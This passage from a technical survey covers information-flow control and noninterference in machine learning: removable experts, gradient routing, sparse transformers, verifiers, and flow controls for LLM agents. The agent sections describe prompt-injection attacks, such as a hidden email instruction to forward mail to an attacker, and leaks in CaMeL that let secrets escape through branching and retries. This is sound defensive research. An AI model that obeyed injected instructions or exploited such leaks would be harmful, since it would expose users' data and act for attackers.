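- a mixture-of-experts layer in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole text, so a later token can displace an earlier one;
- position codes that depend on the total length of the text.

The mask does not stop any part of the prompt from influencing the answer, because the answer comes after the prompt. The proof also assumes fixed weights, although they carry information from the training data.

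### Training data as the source

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on all its repositories, but each engineer may read only some of them. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, define noninterference for this situation. They divide the training data D into security domains d₁, …, dₘ, and a user's access policy a lists the domains that the user may see. Let M_D(a, x) be the probability distribution of outputs for a request x, from a model trained on D. The model satisfies noninterference for the policy a if

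M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every request x,

whenever D and D′ contain the same data in every domain that a allows. The source is the content of the forbidden domains, and each of the two runs includes training as well as use.

Training a separate model for each policy would satisfy this definition, but 50 domains allow 2⁵⁰ policies, about 10¹⁵. Tiwari and colleagues train one module per domain instead. They freeze a model trained on public data and, for each domain, insert a small group of extra layers, called an adapter, before the feed-forward layer in each block. A domain's adapters together form its expert, and training on dⱼ changes only expert j.

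For each request, a gate picks the most relevant experts (three by default) from those the policy allows. The system runs them and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the experts that have best predicted the text so far.

An answer is a function of the public model, the request, the policy, the permitted experts and a few statistics about the permitted domains. If we fix the random choices in training, expert j is a function of dⱼ alone. When D and D′ agree on the permitted domains, all of these inputs are the same, and so is the answer. This proves the guarantee without anyone having to find out what the adapters learned.

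A forbidden domain could also influence the output through the gate. Mixture-of-experts models normally train their gate on all the data, so the forbidden domain could affect which permitted expert answers. Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by turning a sample of the user's text into a vector and comparing it with an average vector for each permitted domain. If the user names a domain, the gate instead uses a table of how well each permitted expert predicts text from that domain.

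The faster gate for very large numbers of domains seems to violate the definition. It sorts all the domains into clusters in advance and picks experts only from the cluster nearest to the request. Suppose a user may see A and B but not C. Depending on what C contains, the clusters might be {A, B} and {C}, or {A} and {B, C}. A request close to A would use experts A and B in the first case and only A in the second. The gate recomputes each cluster's centre from the permitted domains, but that doesn't change which domains share a cluster. Assigning each domain to the nearest of several centres chosen from public data would fix this.

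The team tested the design on GPT-2, with 50 Reddit forums as the domains, and on OPT, another language model, with 79 code repositories. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When the modular model had access to every forum, its perplexity was 38% lower than the public model's. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the forums, which offers no protection, lowered perplexity by 48%. For code, the modular model lowered it by 44–62%, depending on the programming language, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by about 75%.

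With only one forum accessible, the reduction was 11.5%. Models fine-tuned separately for particular policies also did worse when they had fewer domains, so much of this shortfall probably comes from the missing data rather than the architecture.

The design added at most 1.9% to the response time and 13% to the memory used on each GPU. But it used three GPUs in parallel, one per expert, so it needed about three times as much computation. Merging the three experts' weights into one set avoids the extra runs, but this reduced perplexity on Reddit by only 29%.

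### Experts and adapters that can be withdrawn

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to organisations that will not share their data. Each data owner takes a copy of a public 7-billion-parameter model and adds a second feed-forward expert beside the public one in every block. The owner trains only the new expert and its router embedding, a vector that determines how strongly the model favours that expert for a given token. The full model combines the public expert with seven others and has 37 billion parameters.

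Because each expert and its router embedding come from one owner's data, deleting both leaves the model that would have existed if that owner had never taken part. This is no longer true after an optional last step, in which a classifier trained on each owner's private data picks similar examples from the public data and the developers use them to tune all the router embeddings together. Each expert's embedding then depends slightly on every owner's data, so deleting one owner's expert and embedding does not remove that owner's influence on the other embeddings.

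A smaller version with four experts shows what the exact guarantee costs. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score | Can the developer remove a private dataset exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 | It contains none |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | Yes |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | No |
| Unrestricted model, same computation | 46.3 | No |
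| Unrestricted model, same data | 51.5 | No |

The model with exact removal therefore performed about one point worse than the tuned version. The gap to the best unrestricted model was larger, but that model used twice the computation.

Removing an expert protects its dataset only while the expert is absent. The team took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and gave the model the first 32 tokens of each. With the mathematics expert included, the model reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on any of them.

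More recent systems tie adapters to keys or job roles. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train adapters for different policies, such as full disclosure or masking of personal details. An authorised request includes a token that unlocks the sensitive knowledge. *PermDoRA* (2026) merges per-domain adapters into a shared adapter under a role-based access policy.

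A key controls which adapter runs, but noninterference also depends on the data that adapter was trained on. An adapter trained on private records may still produce outputs that depend on those records, even if it was also trained to mask the names in them. A merged adapter can depend on every domain that went into it, so each user needs permission for all of those domains.

### Training a model to confine what it learns

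These designs keep restricted data away from the shared part of the model, which works only if someone has labeled that data correctly. A small adapter may also be too small to learn everything a model would learn in full training. Gradient routing trains the shared and removable parts together.

Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change it to reduce the error on an example. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply these gradients by masks that depend on the example. A mask of 0 blocks an update, so the developer can, for instance, let text about viruses update only certain neurons. The model still uses all its neurons on every text during training. Afterward, the developer deletes the neurons chosen for the virus text.

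In their largest experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the average prediction error by 1.69 on texts related to bioweapons and by 1.94 on general web text, so the rest of the model had clearly come to rely on them. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two of the bioweapons texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. Afterward, the error was 0.18 above its original level on the bioweapons texts and only 0.03 above on general text.

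In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled a version of this method, GRAM, to 5 billion parameters, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every size they tested, deleting modules gave nearly the same results as data filtering, which means training a new model without the restricted data. GRAM needed a fifth as much training as filtering to support five combinations of capabilities.

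None of this proves that the remaining weights are independent of the restricted data. GRAM lets restricted text update the shared weights some of the time (half the time in one of the main experiments). Even if restricted text never updated them directly, it could still affect them.

Suppose a model predicts u + m, where u is a shared weight and m a removable one. Both start at 0, and each training step on ordinary data moves u by a tenth of the remaining error. If the correct answer is 2, the first step moves u to 0.2. But if a restricted example has already set m to 1, the remaining error is 1, and the same step moves u only to 0.1. Deleting m afterwards leaves u at 0.1.

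Selective gradient masking, the variant in *Beyond Data Filtering*, blocks this route for text labeled as safe by setting the removable weights to zero while training on it. If every text had a label and the two parts shared no weights, the remaining part would depend only on permitted data, and deletion would be exact. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, 90% of the non-biology articles were trained on normally, with every weight active and trainable. In the experiment that removed Spanish, the embeddings were trained on both languages.

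In the same paper, when 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the model after deletion was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage, which is the ratio of the second number to the first, was less than 1%. It was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. On Wikipedia, the method reduced general performance by about as much as a 5% cut in training computation would. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) also finds that this training makes the removed subject more separate from the rest inside the model.

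Roland and colleagues also tested adapters on a frozen model trained only on general data, an arrangement that does have an exact guarantee. With 800 million parameters and correct labels, it performed about as well as gradient routing, but it did worse when several adapters were active at once. They caution that their small amounts of restricted data favoured adapters.

The comparison changed when half the training data had no labels. A model's score is the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same prediction error, so a lower score is better for removed subjects. Gradient routing scored 0.60, while adapters and data filtering both scored 0.85. Those two methods treated unlabeled text as general data, so the shared model trained on any restricted material in it. Gradient routing seems to do better because, once a module has specialized in a subject, unlabeled text on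 that subject mostly updates that module. The proof for adapters covers only data labeled as restricted, which is why they removed less than gradient routing, even though gradient routing has no such proof.

### Networks with very few connections

A more drastic option is to remove most of the connections in the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

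On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One circuit, which determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

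A zero weight proves that one value has no direct connection to another, but they may still be connected indirectly through other values. Scattered zeros block few of these indirect connections, as the 768-by-768 example showed. Each neuron in these models draws on at least four values. If every value drew on just four others, six matrices could connect an output to 4⁶ = 4,096 values, twice the width of the model.

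Some parts of the design also carry influence where the weight is zero:

- **RMS normalisation** makes the values depend on each other through their shared scale.
- **A selection step** keeps only the largest quarter of the values at many points and sets the rest to zero. With values of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, the 3 survives. If the 2 rises to 4, the 3 becomes 0, although no weight connects them.
- **A dense table** connects the latest token directly to the score of every possible next token.

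To use the zeros to prove noninterference, a designer would therefore need the separate groups of values described earlier, each with its own normalisation and selection step.

The evidence that these circuits are complete is therefore experimental. Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value and checked that the model could still do the task. They also examined a circuit that determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. The circuit averages a signal over the preceding text. This suggested that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would cause errors, and they did. Comments should not affect the model's answer, and the simple examples used to find the circuit had not revealed that they could.

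*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones. The sparse models match the dense ones only approximately, so a zero weight in a sparse model doesn't prove anything about the dense model it imitates.

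### How removed information can return

Removing every path from a source does not remove the same information from everywhere else. Suppose a forbidden repository contains a password that someone has also pasted into a permitted one. The modular model may reveal it without violating noninterference, because the definition holds the permitted repository fixed. As with McLean's audit log, the forbidden copy predicts the output without causing it. The remedy is to draw the domains so that copies of a secret fall in the same one, which no architecture can do by itself. (Inputs to a decision raise a similar problem, as when a postcode stands in for race.)

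A model can also learn about a missing subject from related material. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed the topic of deadlines and time limits from a model. It still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. Filtering those stories out of the training data instead gave a figure of 65%, so most of this ability evidently came from other stories. Cloud and colleagues give the more worrying example of biological weapons, since general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build them.

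*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing up parameters is impractical for access control, because privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general abilities. This is a strong objection to claims that deleting a module removes a capability. It applies less to Tiwari and colleagues, who claim only that the output does not depend on particular data. Their shared model never learns from the restricted domains, so it contains no restricted knowledge to separate out afterwards. If each expert has to relearn some general skills, accuracy falls or storage grows, but the proof is no weaker.

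Users can also put information back by supplying dangerous material in the prompt, and according to *Beyond Data Filtering*, its models are likely to remain vulnerable to this. Someone with access to the weights can retrain the model. After 350 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture that included 92 million tokens of biology, the model with its biology weights deleted predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles took the same number of steps to reach that level.

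## Information-flow control around a language model

Nothing in a standard transformer prevents one part of a prompt from influencing the answer. One approach leaves the model unchanged and treats it as a closed box. It assumes that any part of the prompt may affect any part of the answer, and controls what the surrounding program does with the answer.

This approach is mainly for agents, programs that let a language model call tools such as an email client or a payment service. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the model obeys them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which tells the agent to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Training and filtering can make such attacks rarer but can't guarantee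 that none will succeed. Flow rules are meant to make it provable that untrusted text cannot determine which action the agent takes.

### One label for the whole context

Costa and colleagues give each piece of data a label that records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When two pieces are combined, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

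A model's context is all the text it receives, including the conversation so far. The model's output gets the combined label of everything in the context, which is the rule for a dense layer applied once to the entire model. Untrusted text therefore cannot have affected an output labeled trusted, whatever the weights are.

The program checks labels before each tool call. Under a typical policy, a payment, including its amount and recipient, must be labeled as trusted, and a message may contain only information its recipients may read.

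The drawback is that once an agent has read one untrusted email, everything it produces is untrusted, so a simple agent that follows these rules can read a bill but can't pay it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The usual remedy is to use two models, or two separate conversations with the same model. One, the planner, decides which tools to call and never reads untrusted text. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

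In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planner turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python. When the program needs something from an untrusted source, such as a date in an email, it asks the quarantined model and stores the reply in a variable. An injected instruction can change the value of that variable but not the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, each variable has tags for its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks them before every tool call.

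Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, plans one step at a time. If a tool's result would raise the label of the planner's context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. To forward three emails, for example, the planner calls `read_emails` and then `send_message` with the variable `#read_emails_0` as the message. This keeps the decision to send the message trusted, even though the message itself is untrusted.

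Sometimes the planner needs a fact about the hidden text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. It can query the quarantined model for a typed output, which software restricts to "true" or "false". An injection could flip the answer but not pass an instruction to the planner. FIDES can include the type in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject an untrusted sentence. A choice among eight options carries at most three bits, but that limit applies to each answer, so many answers together could reveal a lot, as with the PIN.

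Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated user tasks. They did not use typed outputs in these tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
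| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent on average. Travel was the exception because many of its tools are allowed to run on untrusted data. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. (The benchmark's own scoring still counted a few successes, which the team discounted after inspecting them. Some of the discounted attacks had changed the wording of an answer but not the agent's actions.)

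### An email and its recipient

Suppose Alice asks her agent to send a meeting reminder to whoever wrote her last email. Bob wrote it, but it includes injected text asking for a cancellation instead. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, work through a case like this, with the following labels:

| Value | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Alice's request | Trusted |
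| The email's text | The mailbox | Untrusted |
| Recipient, bob@example.com | The quarantined model, from the email's text | Untrusted |
| Subject and body of the reminder | The plan | Trusted |

The email tool requires a trusted subject and body, and the reminder has both, so the tool sends it. The injected text cannot turn the reminder into a cancellation, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The reminder would then go to that address, because this policy does not restrict the recipient.

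A policy requiring a trusted recipient would prevent this but would also block the reminder when the email is harmless. If Alice names Bob's address in her request, the recipient is trusted and the message can be sent.

Suppose she then asks the agent to send Bob a *summary* of the email. The message body is now untrusted, so the policy has to allow untrusted text in messages. The labels still prevent the injected text from changing the recipient or triggering a payment, but they don't ensure that the summary is accurate. The injected text can make it empty or false, and Bob will receive it from Alice's account.

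Better labels at the source can sometimes help. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. The agent could treat that field as trusted and take Bob's address from it instead of from the email's text, but the guarantee would then depend on the mail server.

### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that any sequence of tool calls the agent actually makes would give the same public results if the agent made those calls on data that differed only in its secrets. But the choice of calls may depend on a secret. For example, the earlier program that sets l to 1 if h is 1 and to 0 otherwise satisfies explicit secrecy, because each branch writes a constant. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, since in their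 setting it would essentially forbid writing anything public after reading a secret.

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. CaMeL blocks a program that emails an outsider only when the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold. But it allows this version, where `rich` and `tmp` both start as true:

`if balance > threshold: tmp = False`
`if tmp: rich = False`
`if rich: send_email(...)`

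If the balance is above the threshold, the first line makes `tmp` false and secret. The program then skips the assignment in the second line, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email is sent. Whether the email is sent therefore reveals whether the balance is above the threshold, which is a long-known problem with run-time monitors.

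A second leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also argues that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as exceptions, prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved a noninterference theorem that covers every program in it. Besides ordinary functions and data, it has commands for managing a conversation with a model:

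- `@e` sends the prompt `e` and returns the reply, which may be code to run.
- `fork e` runs `e` and then restores the conversation to its earlier state.
- `clear` empties the conversation.
- `assert l e` stops the program unless the label of `e` is at or below `l`.

In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U (untrusted) and S (secret), and labels combine by union. The conversation has its own label, which covers every message in it. Each reply gets this label, and so does everything that code in the reply computes.

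In LLMbda, a programmer can write a quarantined call by combining `fork`, `clear` and `@`. The reply is still untrusted, but the main conversation never contains the untrusted text. CaMeL and FIDES have this separation built in, while in LLMbda the programmer decides when to use it.

The language also avoids CaMeL's first leak. If a program branches on a secret and, inside the branch, tries to send a message in a public conversation, the interpreter stops it instead of raising the conversation's label.

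### The noninterference theorem

The theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It means that changing data an observer is not allowed to see cannot change the probability of anything the observer can see, except by changing how often the program finishes.

To state it formally, let m be the highest label the observer can see. For a program e that starts with conversation C, let μ(q) be the probability that it finishes with a result that looks like q to this observer. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because the program may run forever or fail a check. Suppose two starting points, (C₀, e₀) and (C₁, e₁), look the same to the observer, and call their probabilities μ₀ and μ₁. Then there is a function ω such that

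μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and the values of ω add up to at most 1.

For prompt injection, we choose m = {S}, so the observer sees everything without the label U. Suppose that with one email in the inbox, the agent makes trusted decision A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. With another email, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and the program stops without a result with probability 0.1. The theorem permits this, since ω can be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The theorem would rule out a second email that gave 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, because ω would have to be at least 0.6 for both, which adds up to 1.2. If the program always finishes, the two distributions must be identical.

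The proof constructs ω by running the program on a modified interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label marks it as hidden from the observer, and returns an empty value instead. The modified interpreter's output doesn't depend on how the two starting points differ, so it gives the same distribution for both. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does, so its distribution can serve as ω.

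The theorem's only assumption about the model is that each conversation determines a probability for every possible reply. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the interpreter they verified is the one that calls the model in practice. But it represents tools and data sources as part of the program, so someone still has to label real sources correctly and put checks on real tools.

### Endorsing untrusted data

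Isolation alone isn't enough for tasks that need untrusted data to reach a protected tool. In systems with several agents, labels also spread from one agent to another. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated such systems without a language model. Adding direct links between agents reduced the share of tool calls affected by sensitive labels, because fewer intermediate agents had to pass the data on. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. But labels kept spreading even with a direct link wherever one agent needed another's results, so the team concluded that agents also need a way to lower labels.

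LLMbda's `endorse` command can mark an untrusted value as trusted. It cannot make a secret value public, and it has no effect in code that runs because of untrusted data. A second theorem shows that endorsements cannot leak secrets, however many a program makes. They do weaken the protection against untrusted data, as intended.

In the email example, the program could endorse Bob's address only if it matches one of eight addresses in Alice's address book. An attacker could then choose among those eight addresses but could not introduce another. The program has to endorse a copy of the address first, then release the copy only if it matches. If it checked the untrusted address first, it would be branching on untrusted data, and an endorsement inside that branch would have no effect.

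One endorsed value can also lead the program to endorse something else. Garby and colleagues offer a wrapper that marks each endorsed value and blocks any further endorsement of it, but they do not formally state what the wrapper guarantees.

### Downgrading without weakening noninterference

Downgrading means lowering a label, and includes both endorsement and declassification. *Robust* downgrading prevents an attacker from influencing what gets released. Researchers have usually treated downgrading as an exception to noninterference, but *The Duality of Information Flow* (Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich, 2026) presents a type system whose noninterference theorem includes it.

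The types can record both what a value depends on and which computations must not use it. A `[secret] string` is a string that depends on secret data. A `![untrusted] bool` is a boolean that computations depending on untrusted data must not use.

In a password checker, a module defines a label for the password that is equivalent to no label inside the module. Code outside the module can't see this definition, so it can remove the label only by calling a function that the module provides. This function returns the checker's answer with the type `![untrusted] bool`. Downgrading is then an ordinary use of a module with a hidden definition.

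If a computation on untrusted data uses the checker's answer despite the restrictions, the theorem guarantees that changing the answer from "yes" to "no" would not affect any part of the program that respects the restrictions.

A login page has to accept guesses from strangers, so the module can provide a second function that removes the restriction but limits the rate of guesses. Earlier systems only required the guess to be endorsed. Gouni and colleagues call this dangerous because endorsing a guess doesn't stop someone from trying every password.

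Noninterference then holds for every label still in force, provided that the downgrading functions give indistinguishable results for indistinguishable inputs. The definition compares two runs, whereas earlier definitions of robust declassification needed four. Gouni and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean. The theorem doesn't show that the second function limits the rate of guesses. The language also has no random choices or calls to a model, so the result does not directly cover LLMbda programs.

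### How much the protection costs in newer tests

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues got a less favourable result when they reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with newer models. They compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. Randori rehearses its plan on made-up data, so it can fix errors before it reads anything untrusted. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

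| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 67 | 71 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 38 | 38 |
| Randori, checks always on | 75 | 65 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 54 |

With so few tasks, each figure is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points or more, so the small differences mean little. Randori also scores better with checks on partly because its protection is weaker. Its tools have looser policies than CaMeL's, and its planner may endorse data.

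Randori resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack, but it also couldn't make legitimate payments described in a file.

Separating the planner from untrusted text prevents most of these attacks even without label checks. In about two-thirds of task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. With its checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in all but 5 of 622 runs.

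*SPA* (2026), which describes another agent that plans before it reads, reports a similar pattern on the wider benchmark. Only four attacks succeeded without flow checks. Turning the checks on stopped all 949 attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The checks rejected about half of all plans, usually because the plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input.

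## Solver proofs that an input does not change the decision

A verifier works from the trained weights, so it can detect cancellations that labels miss. Given a network and a domain, it tries to prove a claim for every input in the domain or find a counterexample. For noninterference, we give it two copies of the network with the same x and ask:

Are there x, s and s′ in the domain for which f(x, s) and f(x, s′) differ by more than δ?

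If no values of x, s and s′ make the two outputs differ by more than δ, s has no influence within the tolerance δ. For x, s and s′ between 0 and 1, the perturbed network from earlier, f(x, s) = ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(−x − s) − 0.99s, has outputs x + 0.01s and x + 0.01s′. These differ by at most 0.01, so a verifier can prove the claim for δ = 0.02. It can refute the claim for δ = 0 with s = 0, s′ = 1 and any x.

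If only the decision matters, the solver searches for two outputs on opposite sides of the threshold, like those of the loan applicant with x = 0.495.

### How a verifier finds the answer

A verifier can't try every input, so it computes a range that must contain each neuron's value. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives each value a lower and an upper limit and passes these limits through the network one operation at a time.

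When x is fixed at 0.2 and s can be anything from 0 to 1 in the original network, where the last weight is 1, the first neuron is between 0.2 and 1.2 and the second is always 0. Subtracting s using interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−0.8, 1.2], but the true output is always 0.2. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the s inside the first neuron and the s in the skip connection as unrelated numbers.

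Linear bounds fix this by recording each value as a formula in the inputs. Here the first neuron is always on, so its formula is x + s. The output is then (x + s) − 0 − s = x, and s cancels.

When a neuron could be either on or off, no single linear formula describes it. Suppose x and s can each be anything from −1 to 1, and let z = x + s, which is between −2 and 2. The verifier encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

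αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

This is called a linear relaxation. The second neuron, ReLU(−z), has similar bounds with −z in place of z. With α = ½ for both neurons, their difference is between z − 1 and z + 1, so the network's output is between x − 1 and x + 1. The s cancels again, but the bounds are loose by 1 on each side, so two copies of the network could seem to differ by as much as 2. With α = 0, s would not cancel. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, therefore adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

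Branch and bound removes the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases. If x + s ≥ 0, the first neuron returns z and the second returns 0. If x + s ≤ 0, the first returns 0 and the second returns −z. The output is exactly x in both cases. The two-copy query has four cases because x + s′ can also have either sign, and the two copies have equal outputs in all four.

In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until the bounds prove the claim in every case or it finds a counterexample. Some tools split the range of an input instead of the state of a neuron. For ReLU networks, the method always gives an answer eventually, but each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. The worst case can therefore be very slow, as the hardness results imply.

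Splitting helps a lot in practice. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and stops if neither settles the claim. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and ran on a GPU, solved 3,164.

### Turning a claim about pairs into a claim about one network

Most verifiers accept only claims about a single network with a box of permitted inputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to put claims about several runs into this form by attaching two small hand-built networks, one that generates the inputs for the runs and one that checks the outputs.

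For noninterference, the first network takes (x, s, s′) and produces the pairs (x, s) and (x, s′). The second takes the two outputs and returns a number that is negative only if the claim is false. The whole construction computes

g(x, s, s′) = δ − |f(x, s) − f(x, s′)|.

Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), g can be written exactly as an ordinary neural network. The verifier then only has to prove that g is never negative.

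It doesn't make the problem easier, however, and Boetius and Leue say that specialised techniques are still needed. Plain intervals, for example, don't capture the fact that the two copies share x. For the perturbed network with all values between 0 and 1, each output gets the range [−0.99, 2], so the difference could seemingly be as large as 2.99.

### LIBRA: splitting the inputs but never the source

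Most of the evidence about trained models comes from fairness research, because the claim that an attribute never changes the outcome is a noninterference claim. Boetius and Leue call this property dependency fairness. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) call it causal fairness in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, where they present LIBRA, a tool that checks it without making a second copy of the network.

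LIBRA's forward pass divides the input space into boxes but never splits along the source, so inputs that differ only in the source fall in the same box. If all the inputs in a box lead to the same outcome, the source has no influence there and the box needs no further work.

The paper's worked example is an invented network with four neurons, which approves or denies credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Age is the source. The user sets two limits: a box may have at most two undecided neurons, meaning neurons that could be either on or off, and it may not be narrower than 0.25. The forward pass then goes as follows:

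- **Amounts from 0 to 0.5.** Three neurons are always on and one is undecided, so the box is ready for the backward pass.
- **Amounts from 0.5 to 1.** All four neurons are undecided, so LIBRA splits the box in two.
- **Amounts from 0.5 to 0.75.** Two neurons are undecided, so this box is ready too.
- **Amounts from 0.75 to 1.** Too many neurons are undecided, and the box is already as narrow as allowed. LIBRA sets it aside.

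This leaves 75% of the input space to analyse. The backward pass starts from each outcome and works out which inputs lead to it. This takes a lot of computation, but the limit on undecided neurons keeps the number of cases small. LIBRA then drops age from the results, which leaves one set of amounts that can lead to approval and another that can lead to denial. Age can change the decision for any amount in both sets.

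In the example, the two sets overlap for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75, which is 21% of the input space. For smaller amounts, LIBRA proves that age never changes the decision. It leaves the quarter it set aside undecided, but the user can analyse that quarter later with looser limits.

### What LIBRA found in trained networks

Urban and colleagues trained networks with 20 hidden neurons on German credit records. They first edited the records so that no two applicants who differed only in age had different outcomes, but the trained networks still used age. For loans above €1,000, age could change the decision on about 6.7% of the input space in the median network. When the team added age bias to the records instead, the figure rose to 23.4%. These percentages are somewhat rough because LIBRA measures each biased region by the size of a box drawn around it.

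The analysis covered the whole input space for these networks. For the larger loans, the median time was between 5 and 97 minutes, depending on the bounding method and the training data, and the slowest case took almost 17 hours.

In another experiment, on census records, the source was gender and the outcome was a prediction of whether someone earned more than $50,000. The table compares an analysis of all possible people with an analysis of single white people aged 53 or younger who have blue-collar jobs in the private sector, a group that makes up 0.009% of the input space. Both analyses used the same bounding method, and each had a limit of 13 hours.

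| Hidden neurons | Everyone: share analysed | Time | Narrow group: share analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 1 h 29 min | 100% | 3 min |
| 80 | 61% | 10 h 25 min | 99.96% | 3 min |
| 320 | 24% | 9 h 42 min | 99.94% | 4 min |
| 1,280 | No result | Over 13 h | 99.95% | 25 min |

Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the input space matters more than the size of the network. On the narrow group, the forward pass alone was enough for the three larger networks, because each box it completed had only one outcome. Proofs on a narrow domain are often easy because the network gives everyone in a small region the same answer, so gender can't change it.

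Networks with a few dozen neurons are more realistic for these datasets than they would be for images or text. Adding layers or neurons, up to 100 layers of 100 neurons, did not improve accuracy on any of the datasets.

### Later verifiers for pairs of runs

Later fairness tools mostly use two copies of the network. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) gives both copies the same input values except for the protected attributes, and encodes the query as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided ReLU, such a program can use a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Two copies are enough even for an attribute with many values, because if every pair of values gives the same decision, all the values do.

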